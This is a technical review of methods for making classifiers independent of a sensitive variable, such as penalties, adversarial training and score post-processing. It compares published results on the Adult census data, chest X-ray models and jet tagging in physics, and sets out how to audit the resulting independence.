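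Because results vary between seeds, a λ that does well on average can still produce a bad classifier. A lender deploys one trained model, so that model has to meet the limit itself.

A small validation set adds noise to the measured gap. With 1,000 people in each group and about half of them accepted, the gap has a standard error of 2.2 points, too large to enforce a limit of 3 points. Reducing the standard error to half a point takes about 20,000 people per group. The measured gap also averages above zero even when the true gap is zero, because it is an absolute value and chance differences in either direction count as positive.

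The developer also has to choose when to stop each run. Kasieczka and Shih, for example, kept the version of each network with the lowest validation loss. A validation loss used this way should include the penalty, because selecting on the classification loss alone will favour versions that still depend on Z.

### Choosing a point

The simplest rule for choosing the strength is to set a limit on dependence and pick the most accurate classifier that meets it. Another is to set a limit on the accuracy lost and pick the classifier with the least dependence. A third is to fix a trade-off between the two, for instance by counting one point of accuracy as equal to two points of parity gap. All three rules involve a value judgement, so developers should choose one before they see the results. Afterwards, they can find a rule to justify almost any classifier.

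Physicists have a better option because they can calculate what they ultimately want. Bradshaw, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers*, give an approximate formula for the statistical significance of a search:

significance = n_s / √(n_b + σ²),

where n_s and n_b are the numbers of signal and background jets that the classifier keeps, and σ is the systematic uncertainty in the background. Suppose an unconstrained classifier keeps 100 signal jets and 400 background jets, but distorts the mass distribution so much that the background is uncertain by 10%, or 40 jets. The significance is 100/√2,000, or 2.2. A constrained classifier might keep 900 background jets along with the same 100 signal jets, but with an uncertainty of only 2%, or 18 jets. Its significance is 2.9, so it is the better choice even though it lets through more than twice as much background. The best λ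 is the one with the highest significance.

### A sweep on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon's experiment shows what a sweep can reveal. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict high incomes, and an adversary to predict sex from the last of those layers. They kept the learning rate, batch size and length of training the same and changed only the adversary's weight. The errors for men and women below follow from the sums and differences that they report:

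| Adversary weight | Error overall | Error for men | Error for women | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 19.7% | 8.1% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% | 2.8 points |
| Reject everyone | 24.6% | 31.0% | 11.3% | 0 |

Up to a weight of 5, parity improves with little loss of accuracy. The gap falls by 15.7 points and the error rises by 0.9, or about 0.06 points of error for each point of parity. Going from 5 to 50 reduces the gap by only 0.4 points more and raises the error by another 3.5, which is about 150 times as much error per point. At a weight of 50, the classifier's error is almost halfway between that of the ordinary network and that of rejecting everyone. For women, its error is already slightly higher than the 11.3% that would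 result from predicting a low income for every woman.

Limiting the gap to 5 points would give a weight of 5, as would accepting the loss of one point of accuracy for each point removed from the gap. Limiting the lost accuracy to half a point would give a weight of 1. Choosing the smallest gap is a bad rule because it is the only one that would give a weight of 50.

The poor return on the last step has two plausible explanations. With so little dependence left, the adversary has little real signal to learn from, and a weight of 50 mostly amplifies its mistakes. Alternatively, the adversary may still have been removing information about sex from the hidden layer, which the parity gap does not measure. The adversary's loss would help distinguish these explanations, but Zhao and Gordon do not report it.

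There is also only one result for each weight, so we can't tell how much it would vary between seeds. The test set has 15,060 people, which gives the gap a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so a gap of 3.2 can't be distinguished from one of 2.8. The result for a weight of 0.1, slightly worse than no adversary on both measures, is probably noise too. The jump in weight from 5 to 50 is also too large to show where the error starts to climb. A second round with weights such as 3, 10 and 20 would show this.

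### Distance correlation against an adversary in physics

Kasieczka and Shih (2020) made an early direct comparison of the two main approaches. They recreated an earlier study by ATLAS, another of the collider's large detectors, in which classifiers had to separate jets produced by W bosons from ordinary jets, the background. They set each classifier's threshold to keep half of the W jets and counted how many background jets it rejected for each background jet it kept. They measured dependence as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the background's mass distributions before and after this selection.

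The two approaches gave about the same trade-off between accuracy and independence from mass, both for a small network and for a larger one that used jet images. The same was true when the task was to recognise top quarks. Both approaches did better than uBoost and some simpler corrections. The image network was better than the small one when allowed to depend on mass, but the two networks were about equally good at the highest levels of independence.

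The argument for distance correlation was therefore convenience rather than accuracy, since it added one setting while the adversary more than doubled the number of settings. The paper plots the spread over six seeds only for distance correlation, but reports that the adversary's spread was comparable. So a well-tuned adversary can be as good as a penalty, though it is unclear how often people tune one that well.

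They also tried planing, a much older technique that weights the training jets so that signal and background have identical mass distributions. Mass by itself is then no longer evidence of the label. The result lay on the same trade-off curve as distance correlation. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly found that planing and another method, which rescales the inputs, performed about as well as an adversary or uBoost and needed less computation. They tested jets with two, three and four internal branches.

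Planing has no λ, so it gives a single point instead of a curve. It also does not guarantee independence, because heavier background jets will still get higher scores if they look more like signal in other respects. Planing is a useful baseline because it is easy to apply, and a more elaborate method is worth using only if it performs better.

### Tests on data without the bias

Kavak and colleagues compared their version of distance correlation with seven other methods on six data sets. In most of them, a misleading variable was related to the label in the training data but not in the test data. In the bird photographs, for instance, the background usually matched the kind of bird in training but not in testing. They also added errors to the training labels in these data sets, to make classifiers more likely to rely on the misleading variable.

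In this table, the last column is an ordinary network trained on data without the bias, which shows what was achievable:

| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Adversary | Distance correlation | Ordinary, unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | R² | 0.417 | 0.467 | 0.687 | 0.757 |
| Artificial light spots | R² | 0.281 | 0.647 | 0.751 | 0.889 |
| Faces lit from different angles | Balanced accuracy | 60.7% | 69.2% | 77.0% | 97.6% |
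| Faces with different skin tones | Balanced accuracy | 74.4% | 84.6% | 85.0% | 90.4% |
| Birds | Balanced accuracy | 73.0% | 84.5% | 87.4% | 90.8% |
| Pairs of sentences | Accuracy in the worst group | 61.6% | 35.6% | 76.0% | – |

R² is the share of the variation in a continuous outcome that the predictions explain, and balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each label. The distance correlation figures are for the single-shot form. For the artificial shapes, distance correlation recovered 79% of the performance lost to the bias, while the adversary recovered only 15%. For skin tone, the two methods were practically equal. On the sentence pairs, where negation words were the misleading clue, the adversary did much worse than no correction.

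These numbers don't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses by being independent of the sensitive variable. The test data no longer contained the relationship that an ordinary network uses, so ignoring that relationship could only help. On test data like the training data, the ordinary network would probably have been the most accurate. The comparison is therefore much more relevant to a hospital that wants a classifier to work on different patients than to a lender whose future applicants will resemble its past ones.

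Kavak and colleagues also chose each method's settings on a validation set without the bias. Developers rarely have such a set. If every label occurs with every value of Z in their validation data, they can approximate one by weighting the examples so that the label and Z become unrelated.

They mostly searched larger grids of settings for the rival methods than for their own. They suggest this may be why CIRCE, another penalty for conditional dependence, did best on the bird data, with 89.4%. A larger grid is not always better, however, because they took the ranges from earlier work on other problems. Still, their method's advantage over the adversary is large on several data sets and appears with both images and text.

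### Penalties and an adversary on the Adult data

Liu and colleagues compared their Cauchy-Schwarz penalty with a wide range of alternatives. Their test data did contain the same dependence as the training data. These are their average results for the Adult data with sex as Z:

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85.6% | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
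| Difference in averages | 82.4% | 1.3 points | 20.2 points |
| Mutual information from averages | 81.8% | 0.7 points | 12.5 points |
| HSIC | 82.9% | 2.7 points | 18.5 points |
| Distance covariance | 82.3% | 4.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Maximal correlation | 80.1% | 3.8 points | 6.8 points |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3% | 2.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Adversary | 81.6% | 16.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | 80.3% | 5.8 points | 2.1 points |

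In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the adversary lowered accuracy by 4 points and on average did not change the parity gap. On the same census data, Zhao and Gordon's adversary reduced the gap to 3.2 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. Liu and colleagues tried adversary weights only between 0.5 and 3.5, while more than half of the improvement in Zhao and Gordon's sweep came between 1 and 5. Weights in two different implementations are not strictly comparable, but a sevenfold range is very narrow for a setting whose scale nobody knows in advance. Liu and colleagues searched a much wider range for their own penalty, from 0.000001 to 150. Their result is good evidence that adversarial training easily goes wrong, but we can't infer much from it about how well the method can work.

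This comparison uses unnormalised distance covariance, which also falls when all the scores move closer together. The results for it may therefore not apply to distance correlation.

The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty has the best combination of results in the table, and the trade-off curves support this ranking. The parity gap rose sharply once accuracy exceeded about 82% for several of the other penalties, compared with about 85% for Cauchy-Schwarz.

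However, some of the supporting experiments have conflicting results. Liu and colleagues say that their main experiments used a moderate kernel bandwidth, such as 10. But when they varied the bandwidth, 10 gave a parity gap of 20.3 points, larger than with no penalty. With a bandwidth of 1, accuracy was 84.7% in one experiment and 24.8% in another. An independent replication would be valuable before anyone relies on this ranking.

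The run with 24.8% accuracy also shows why a small parity gap, in this case only 3.4 points, can be meaningless. Liu and colleagues call the classifier nearly random, but about a quarter of the people in the data have high incomes, so predicting a high income for almost everybody gives an accuracy of about 24.8%. The scores still ranked people fairly well. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random person with label 1 scores higher than a random person with label 0, was 85%. Nearly all the scores were above the threshold, and a higher threshold would have restored much of the accuracy and perhaps widened the parity gap again.

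### An adversary on interpretable features

Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, tested an adversary on a different kind of classifier, a concept bottleneck model. This model first scores an image for many describable concepts, such as "a stove", and then predicts the label from those scores. The task was to recognise 200 actions in 20,792 photographs of people, and the adversary was trained to predict the person's gender from the model's output.

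| Model | Accuracy without adversary | With adversary | Bias amplification without adversary | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 44.1% | 42.8% | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| Concept model with few connections | 41.5% | 40.1% | 8.2% | 6.9% |
| Concept model using only the strongest concepts | 43.4% | 42.7% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

Tong and colleagues report that accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.3 points, although their own table implies a drop of almost 1.5 points for the second model. These losses seem small, but the adversary removed only 16% to 20% of the bias amplification.

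Bias amplification is also a more lenient measure than the parity gap. Tong and colleagues calculated it by first measuring how well one can guess a person's gender from the predicted action. They then added random errors to the true actions until these were as inaccurate as the predictions, measured how well one can guess gender from them, and subtracted this from the first result. A model with zero amplification may still predict "cooking" far more often for women if women are cooking in more of the photographs.

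They also deleted about 50 of the concepts most closely associated with gender and retrained the model, but it was no fairer. They think the model recovered the same information from the remaining concepts, just as a lender's model can rebuild a deleted variable from its proxies.

### Correcting the scores after training

Post-processing leaves the trained classifier as it is and changes its scores or thresholds. To achieve demographic parity between two groups, a lender can rank applicants within each group and accept the same share of each. As explained earlier, the most accurate rule that satisfies parity has this form if the scores are accurate probabilities.

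Physicists need the same thing for mass, which is a continuous variable. The simplest correction assumes that the background's average score changes linearly with mass, and subtracts that trend. Fixed-efficiency regression instead finds the threshold that a chosen share of the background exceeds at each mass, and subtracts it from the score. Kasieczka and Shih included both in their comparison.

A fixed-efficiency correction works only for the share of background it was designed to keep. Suppose background scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 at a mass of 60 GeV, and between 0 and 0.8 at 80 GeV. The top 10% of scores begins at 0.36 at 60 GeV and at 0.72 at 80 GeV. If we subtract these values from the scores, a threshold of 0 keeps 10% of the background at both masses. But a looser threshold of −0.18 keeps 55% at 60 GeV and only 33% at 80 GeV.

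Replacing each score with its rank among background jets of the same mass avoids this. A jet that scores higher than 95% of the background at its mass gets 0.95. The new background scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every mass, so they are independent of mass, and any threshold keeps the same fraction of background at every mass. Jets with the same mass stay in the same order, so the classifier loses only its ability to separate signal from background by mass.

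Real jets rarely have exactly the same mass, so one has to learn a transformation that changes smoothly with mass. Algren, Golling and Raine (2023), in *Decorrelation using Optimal Transport*, compared two ways to learn one. The first is a conditional flow, an invertible neural network that turns the scores at each mass into the same standard distribution, such as a normal distribution. The second is optimal transport, which learns the transformation that gives the scores the same distribution at every mass while moving them as little as possible. Its target can be any distribution one can sample from, including that of the classifier's own scores with the masses shuffled.

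One study trained a classifier on 840,000 jets of each of three kinds and corrected its scores using only the background jets. For a single score, both methods removed the visible dependence on mass and kept about the same share of the signal. The flow distorted the background's mass distribution less, except when the selection was very strict. Within narrow ranges of mass, the classifier separated the classes as well as it had before the correction.

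Optimal transport did better than the flow when the classifier gave three scores, one for each kind of jet. With several scores, a flow may change the order of the jets in ways that lose information. The optimal transport map is the gradient of a convex function, which extends order preservation to several dimensions. Algren and colleagues did not compare either method with a penalty or an adversary, so their results do not show whether correcting the scores is better than constrained training. They point out that one can combine the two.

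### What post-processing needs

All these corrections need the value of Z for every new case. Physicists measure the mass of every jet, so they have this value, but Zhao and Gordon note that many organisations do not know the group of the person they are deciding about. A penalty or an adversary needs Z only during training, unless the developer also makes it an input.

Using a guess instead of the true group weakens the correction. In the made-up population from the first section, parity requires accepting people in group 0 when u is above −1 and people in group 1 when u is above 0. Suppose the lender has to guess the group and is wrong about a random 20% of people. Members of group 0 whom it mistakes for group 1 face the stricter threshold, which only 50% of group 0 pass. Members of group 1 whom it mistakes for group 0 face the looser threshold, which 92% of group 1 pass. The acceptance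 rates become 71% for group 0 and 79% for group 1, so a gap of 8 points returns.

If Z is available, post-processing is much easier to tune. The developer trains one classifier and then gradually moves the thresholds from their original values to those that give parity. The sweep takes seconds, and random variation between training runs doesn't obscure the comparison. If the required level of parity changes later, the developer can adjust the thresholds without retraining the classifier.

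Equalized odds is harder to achieve because it requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates. Each threshold gives a group one pair of these rates, so the groups can match only if their ROC curves, which plot these pairs, meet at a useful point. Otherwise the lender has to decide some cases at random in the group it predicts better, which reduces accuracy and may be hard to justify to applicants.

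This helps explain the weak result for post-processing in Liu and colleagues' table. The method was designed to equalize error rates, and it left the smallest gap in true positive rates. Its parity gap of 5.8 points and accuracy of 80.3% are not evidence against group thresholds designed for parity. As described earlier, such thresholds outperformed a published training method in Wilms and Heitz's test on the same data.

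But that test favoured post-processing, because the thresholds used sex and the trained classifiers did not. For a developer who may use Z at decision time, group thresholds are the baseline that a trained classifier needs to outperform. For one who may not, they are only a benchmark for measuring how much the restriction reduces accuracy.

### Why published results disagree

The accuracy lost by enforcing independence depends heavily on the data, so a figure from one data set may not hold for another. With the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, Liu and colleagues lost 2.3 points of accuracy on the Adult data and 2.6 on the COMPAS data, but only 0.2 on a newer and larger set of census records. On a set of celebrity photographs, labeled by whether somebody had judged the person attractive, accuracy fell from 78% to 65%. The ordinary network had a parity gap of 52 points between men and women there, so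 parity meant changing a large share of its decisions. The other penalties had similar losses.

The ranking of methods can reverse when dependence is measured differently. In the Adult comparison, penalising the difference in averages gave the second-smallest parity gap but the largest gap in true positive rates, 20 points compared with 8 for ordinary training. This makes it the worst method in the table for someone who cares about equality of opportunity. The penalty did what it was designed to do, but because a smaller share of women than men have high incomes, a classifier that accepts both equally often tends to accept a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men.

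Many comparisons also report only one result for each method, and the gaps differ. In the same table, mutual information has an accuracy of 81.8% and a gap of 0.7 points, while Cauchy-Schwarz has a higher accuracy (83.3%) but a larger gap (2.4 points). The difference may only mean that the researchers chose a stronger setting for one of them. Full curves of accuracy against gap avoid this problem because readers can compare accuracies at the same gap.

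The comparisons also depend on how much effort goes into tuning each method. Kasieczka and Shih tuned their adversary by hand until it matched their own method, while Liu and colleagues searched a short list of weights and got an adversary that did nothing useful. Both groups, like Kavak and colleagues, were testing a penalty they had proposed or introduced to their field, and all three found their penalty at least as good as the adversary. People usually know best how to tune their own method, so these comparisons may favor the penalties, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

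A developer can avoid most of these problems by repeating the comparison on their own data. Every method should start from the same network, get the same number of training runs and have the same access to Z. Three methods are enough to start with: group thresholds (if the developer may use them), distance correlation, and planing or a similar reweighting. An adversary is worth adding if there is time to search its settings widely and run the most promising ones with at least ten seeds.

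## Checking that the independence is real

After a sweep, the developer chooses a classifier because its measured dependence on the sensitive variable Z is acceptably small. That measurement may understate the real dependence, because training pushed it down and the developer then selected for a low value. An audit measures the dependence again, on new cases and in ways that training did not target.

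### The audit in order

1. Set aside test data that played no part in training, stopping or tuning, and keep all of one person's records on the same side of the split.
2. Before seeing any results, write down the independence condition, the measure, the groups and the largest acceptable value.
3. Calculate the measure with a confidence interval.
4. Run a permutation test of independence on the scores.
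5. Train a fresh probe, stronger than the training adversary, to predict Z.
6. Calculate each group's acceptance and error rates at the threshold that the classifier will actually use.

The first step may take more than one extra set of data. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) uses five separate sets of patients from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays: one for training, one for choosing when to stop training, one for development, one for tuning the probe and one for the final test.

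Testing for independence on the same data used to enforce it can make the result meaningless. He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied LEACE in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. This method removes whatever a linear model could use to predict Z from a network's features. A linear probe always performs exactly at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, however much the features reveal about Z for new people.

Researchers often don't set a fairness threshold in advance. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Eleven compared results across groups of mothers, and none had set a threshold beforehand. Without one, a developer can report whichever measure improved. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, for example, balanced sampling and an adversary narrowed the gap in false positives between the sexes but widened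 the gap in sensitivity, the share of actual cases that the model detects.

### Sampling error in a small group

Suppose a lender's test set has 1,000 people in group 0 and 50 in group 1, and the classifier accepts 400 and 16 of them. The parity gap is 40% − 32% = 8 points, with a standard error of

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 1,000 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 50) = 0.068.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −5 to 21 points, so the lender can't rule out exact parity or a gap of 20 points. The lender can claim that the gap is below a limit only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

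Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 50 people in group 1. Even with unlimited data on group 0, we would need about 930 people from group 1 to narrow the interval to 3 points either side. If the classifier's true acceptance rate were 40% in both groups, the gap measured with samples of this size would still average nearly 6 points in absolute value.

Published results sometimes depend on very few people. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* reports that an adversary raised the share of diabetes cases detected among patients over 50 by 22 points. The test data included only nine such cases, so the improvement was two patients. On the same data, the gap between age groups grew from 10 to 22 points because detection got worse for patients under 30. Over five random seeds, the average gap fell by 2.5 points, which was less than its standard deviation. The researchers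 had also used the test data to choose the adversary's strength. They acknowledge both problems and conclude that the improvement may be due to chance.

Checking equalized odds is harder than checking demographic parity because it requires correct labels, which can be expensive. Unlabelled cases can help. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) describes an audit that used 500 X-rays labelled by radiologists and 64,740 unlabelled ones. Using both reduced the variance of the estimated gap in true positive rates by 61%, about as much as having two and a half times as many labelled images would.

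### The permutation test

A permutation test shows how large the measure would be if S and Z were unrelated. The auditor shuffles the values of Z among the people in the test set, recalculates the measure, and repeats this, say, 999 times. If k of the recalculated measures are at least as large as the original, the p-value is (k + 1)/1,000. A small p-value is evidence of dependence.

The auditor has to shuffle Z in a way that matches the independence condition being tested. For demographic parity, the auditor shuffles Z among everyone. For equalized odds, the auditor shuffles Z only within each label, because shuffling across labels would make even a perfect classifier fail whenever base rates differ. For a jet classifier, the auditor shuffles the masses of the background jets only.

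When people have several records each, the auditor has to shuffle people rather than records. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) shuffled race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance, and then tested for differences in false positive rates. A sound test should raise a false alarm about 5% of the time. Their test, which resampled whole patients, did so 5.2% of the time, while a test that counted every image as a separate case did so 52% of the time.

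One of the hospitals had about four test images per patient. If a patient's four images always received the same decision, they would provide only as much information as one image, and treating them as independent would make the standard error half as large as it should be.

### What a fresh probe recovers

An adversary may fail to predict Z only because it hasn't kept up with changes in the classifier during training. A probe doesn't have this problem because it is trained after the classifier is finished.

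Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed how large the difference can be. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. An adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age from the network's internal features. The data were balanced, so guessing was right 50% of the time, and the adversaries ended up at about that level. Elazar and Goldberg then froze each network and trained a new probe with the same architecture as the adversary:

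| Task and sensitive variable | Probe accuracy, ordinary training | Probe accuracy, adversarial training | Implied parity gap after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

The last column is calculated from the probe's accuracy, a. If the two groups are the same size, using the probe's guess as a yes-or-no decision gives a parity gap of 2a − 1. Anyone given the features in the first row could therefore use them to make decisions with a gap of at least 12 points. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the probe's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 59.7%, which implies a gap of 19 points.

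The adversary removed some information, especially about race. Larger adversaries, higher weights and several adversaries at once removed more, but none removed all of it.

Newer methods remove more of the information about the sensitive variable. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a method partly on tweets from the same collection, using three kinds of probe. In the mention task, guessing was right 50.1% of the time. A neural network reached 52.9%, a support vector machine 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour method 57.3%, so an auditor who tried only the neural network would have missed most of the leakage.

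The kind of probe matters even more when the method is designed to block only one kind of model. He et al. applied LEACE, a linear erasure method, to features from four image networks, using 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. They measured leakage by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, a linear probe reached only 0.54 to 0.55, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. These experiments did not test adversarial training, but an audit of either method should use a probe that can detect patterns the training method could not.

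The probe must also match the independence condition being claimed, so a developer who claims equalized odds has to test within each label. He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays in which the label was a collapsed lung and Z was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, a probe still predicted the tube with an AUC of 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis, so the features revealed more than the diagnosis does. A probe that was not given the diagnosis could have hidden this, because its AUC of 0.80 was below the 0.89 achievable from the diagnosis alone. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) also reports that low leakage overall does not generally mean low leakage within each class.

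A probe's result needs a benchmark too, because a useless probe will sometimes beat chance. The auditor can train the same probe on shuffled values of Z to see how well it does by luck. He and colleagues used such a benchmark, which put the limit at 0.58 for the X-rays.

Finally, the auditor should probe whatever the lender will share with others, which may be only the score or may include the features.

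### Decisions at the threshold in use

Comparing the AUC in each group, as many audits do, is a poor test of independence. Suppose a classifier gives everyone in group 1 a score 0.1 higher than an otherwise identical person in group 0. This doesn't change the ranking within either group, so each group's AUC stays the same, but a shared threshold accepts more of group 1.

Lotfinia and colleagues found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models, none of them trained for independence. No model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between racial groups at either of the two hospitals that recorded race. But false positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 percentage points at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

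The AUC result is weaker than it seems because the test may have missed some real differences. At the first hospital, a difference typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, and the typical difference was 0.060. The gaps in false positives are much clearer.

A penalty on the whole score can also miss a gap at one threshold. Suppose that 20% of group 0 score 0.68 and 20% of group 1 score 0.72, while everyone else's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With groups of equal size, the average scores differ by less than 0.01, and the squared distance correlation between score and group is only 0.004. Yet at a threshold of 0.70, the acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for group 1. Plotting the parity gap against the threshold shows this as a spike near 0.70.

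The auditor should report which group has the higher rate and the size of the gap. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) limited the difference between men's and women's average scores on the Adult data. A small neural network's detection rate for high incomes was 8.7 points higher for men without this limit and 8.7 points higher for women with it. An audit that gave only the size of the gap would have reported no change. The figures varied by about 5 points between runs, so the exact match is a coincidence, but the gap also changed direction in their other model. As a penalty gets stronger, such a gap passes through zero before reversing, so a value near zero in one run is poor evidence of equal opportunity.

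### Combinations of attributes

In the earlier example, where men in one group and women in the other received all the high scores, the classifier would pass separate audits for sex and group. The problem appears only in a table with a row for every combination of sex and group.

Real differences between groups can also vary across combinations of attributes. At the first of Lotfinia and colleagues' hospitals, in every age band below 80, most models had their lowest false positive rate for Hispanic patients. Among patients 80 or older, most models had their lowest rate for Black patients. Among patients under 40, the typical model wrongly flagged 13% of X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from white patients. It also detected only 50% of the findings in these Hispanic patients, but 70% in the white patients.

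A disparity across one attribute is sometimes due to another. False positive rates differed by type of insurance in 116 of the 117 models, but the insurance groups also differed in age. Within age bands, the difference remained significant in only 18 models, although the groups were smaller.

Combinations of sensitive variables are hard to check mainly because the groups are small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 people has an average of 250 in each. Even if the classifier's true acceptance rate were 50% in every group, the highest and lowest of the 40 measured rates would differ by about 14 percentage points by chance. To account for this with the permutation test, the auditor repeatedly shuffles people among the 40 combinations, records the difference between the highest and lowest rates each time, and compares the real difference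 with the shuffled ones.

### Moving to a new population

A classifier that passes the audit at one hospital may fail it at another, because differences in patients, scanners or diagnostic practices can change how the scores relate to Z.

The evidence from medical imaging is mostly discouraging. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested models for X-rays and images of skin and eyes on outside data. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, models that were fair on their original data after correction were not consistently fair on new data. *FairGen* (2026) describes a method that balances training data with synthetic medical images. On three outside sets of patients, the method did well on some fairness measures and less well on others.

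Some improvements do carry over. *AdFair-CLIP* (2025) used an adversary to train chest X-ray models. Their fairness for race, averaged over five measures, was 44% better than an ordinary model's after further training on a few examples, and 32% better after transfer learning. A rival method's improvement fell from 34% to 14%. This is the most direct evidence here for adversarial training, but we can't tell from percentage improvements how large the remaining gaps were.

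Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, studied a different remedy, giving small groups more weight or adding synthetic patients. They trained classifiers on records from Boston and Stanford to predict deaths among patients hospitalized with heart failure, then tested them on later Stanford patients. The effect on fairness depended on the type of classifier and on how closely the new patients resembled those in the training data.

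Lotfinia and colleagues trained their models on data from both hospitals and used the same thresholds at each, but the typical gap in false positives was twice as large at one hospital as at the other. The smaller gap may be partly because that hospital's data covered only three of the four racial groups.

Combining hospitals in one test can also be misleading. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all the patients, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUC, although none did at either hospital alone. All the Hispanic patients came from one hospital and most of the Asian patients from the other, so comparing races partly meant comparing hospitals. An audit should report each hospital separately.

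Few developers do even the basic check. In the review of 78 fetal ultrasound studies, 27 tested their model at an outside centre, where accuracy typically fell by 6 points. A hospital should repeat the audit on its own patients before using a classifier, and again when its patients or equipment change.

### The warning from physics

Physicists often cannot measure directly how wrong a simulation is, so they run a second simulation based on different assumptions and treat the difference between the two as the uncertainty. Ghosh and Nachman showed that training a classifier to ignore this difference can reduce the estimated uncertainty without reducing the actual uncertainty.

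Suppose a classifier accepts 100 background jets in the simulation Pythia, 140 in the simulation Herwig and 130 in real collisions. A physicist who relies on Pythia is wrong by 30 jets, which is within the stated uncertainty of 40, the difference between the two simulations. Now suppose adversarial training lowers the Herwig count to 120 and leaves the other two unchanged. The stated uncertainty falls to 20, but the error is still 30. Ghosh and Nachman's jet experiment, described earlier, followed this pattern, with the simulation Sherpa in place of real collisions.

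Ghosh and Nachman found the same problem with another kind of uncertainty. Calculations of particle collisions use only the first terms of a long series, so the result depends on an arbitrary setting called a scale. Physicists halve and double the scale and take the spread of results as the uncertainty. Ghosh and Nachman trained a classifier to recognise events with a single top quark, while an adversary tried to predict the scale from the classifier's score. The spread shrank by at least half. But the difference between the simple calculation and a more accurate one, which was about 15% for an ordinary classifier, stayed the same or grew, so the smaller spread would have made the result look more precise than it was. The classifier also became about half as good at rejecting background.

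Adding the third simulation to the training would not solve this, because a fourth might differ again. Ghosh and Nachman advise against removing such uncertainties until physicists know all of their components. They do not object to making a classifier independent of jet mass to keep the background smooth. The mass of every jet is known, whereas the difference between two simulations is only a stand-in for an unknown error.

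### Why the penalised measure is weak evidence

A small value of a dependence measure is reasonable evidence that a classifier is independent of the sensitive variable Z, but it is much weaker evidence once the classifier has been trained to make that value small. Training can produce a classifier that still depends on Z in a way the measure barely detects.

Retraining can similarly undo a correction. Tong and colleagues deleted gender-related concepts from their image classifier and retrained it, but the classifier became no fairer. When they instead kept the original model and set those concepts to zero at test time, bias amplification fell by 0.3 to 0.5 points. This small improvement appeared only when the model's other weights stayed fixed.

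The best response is to test with something that has different weaknesses from the training penalty:

| Training method | Independent check |
|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | Parity gap at every threshold |
| Distance correlation | A flexible probe, or HSIC with a narrow bandwidth |
| Adversary | Permutation test with distance correlation, and probes of other kinds |
| Insensitivity to two simulations | A third simulation that training did not use |

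These checks lose their value if the developer keeps retraining until one classifier passes. Suppose an audit catches an unacceptable classifier 80% of the time. If a developer submits five equally bad classifiers, each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Reusing the same test data adds another problem, because the developer gradually tunes the classifier to the people in it. After a failed audit, the developer should therefore do further development on other data and report how many classifiers failed before one passed.

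## When independence makes decisions fairer, and what the law allows

An audit can show that a classifier's scores are independent of the sensitive variable Z, but not that its decisions are fairer. Whether they are fairer depends on why the groups' labels differ and on who gains and loses when the decisions change. The law also limits how a developer may use Z, and some of the methods that work best in theory are the hardest to use legally.

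### The case for parity, tested on lending

Demographic parity can be justified even when every label is correct, though the argument for it usually starts from biased labels. Suppose a bank has charged one group higher interest for years, and the group defaults more often as a result. The defaults happened, so cleaning the data won't remove them. A classifier trained on them will deny loans to members of the group because of what the bank did, and demographic parity prevents this.

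A loan can also pay for training or a business, which makes the next loan easier to repay. Equalized odds lets a group with a low base rate of repayment keep receiving fewer loans, whatever caused the low rate.

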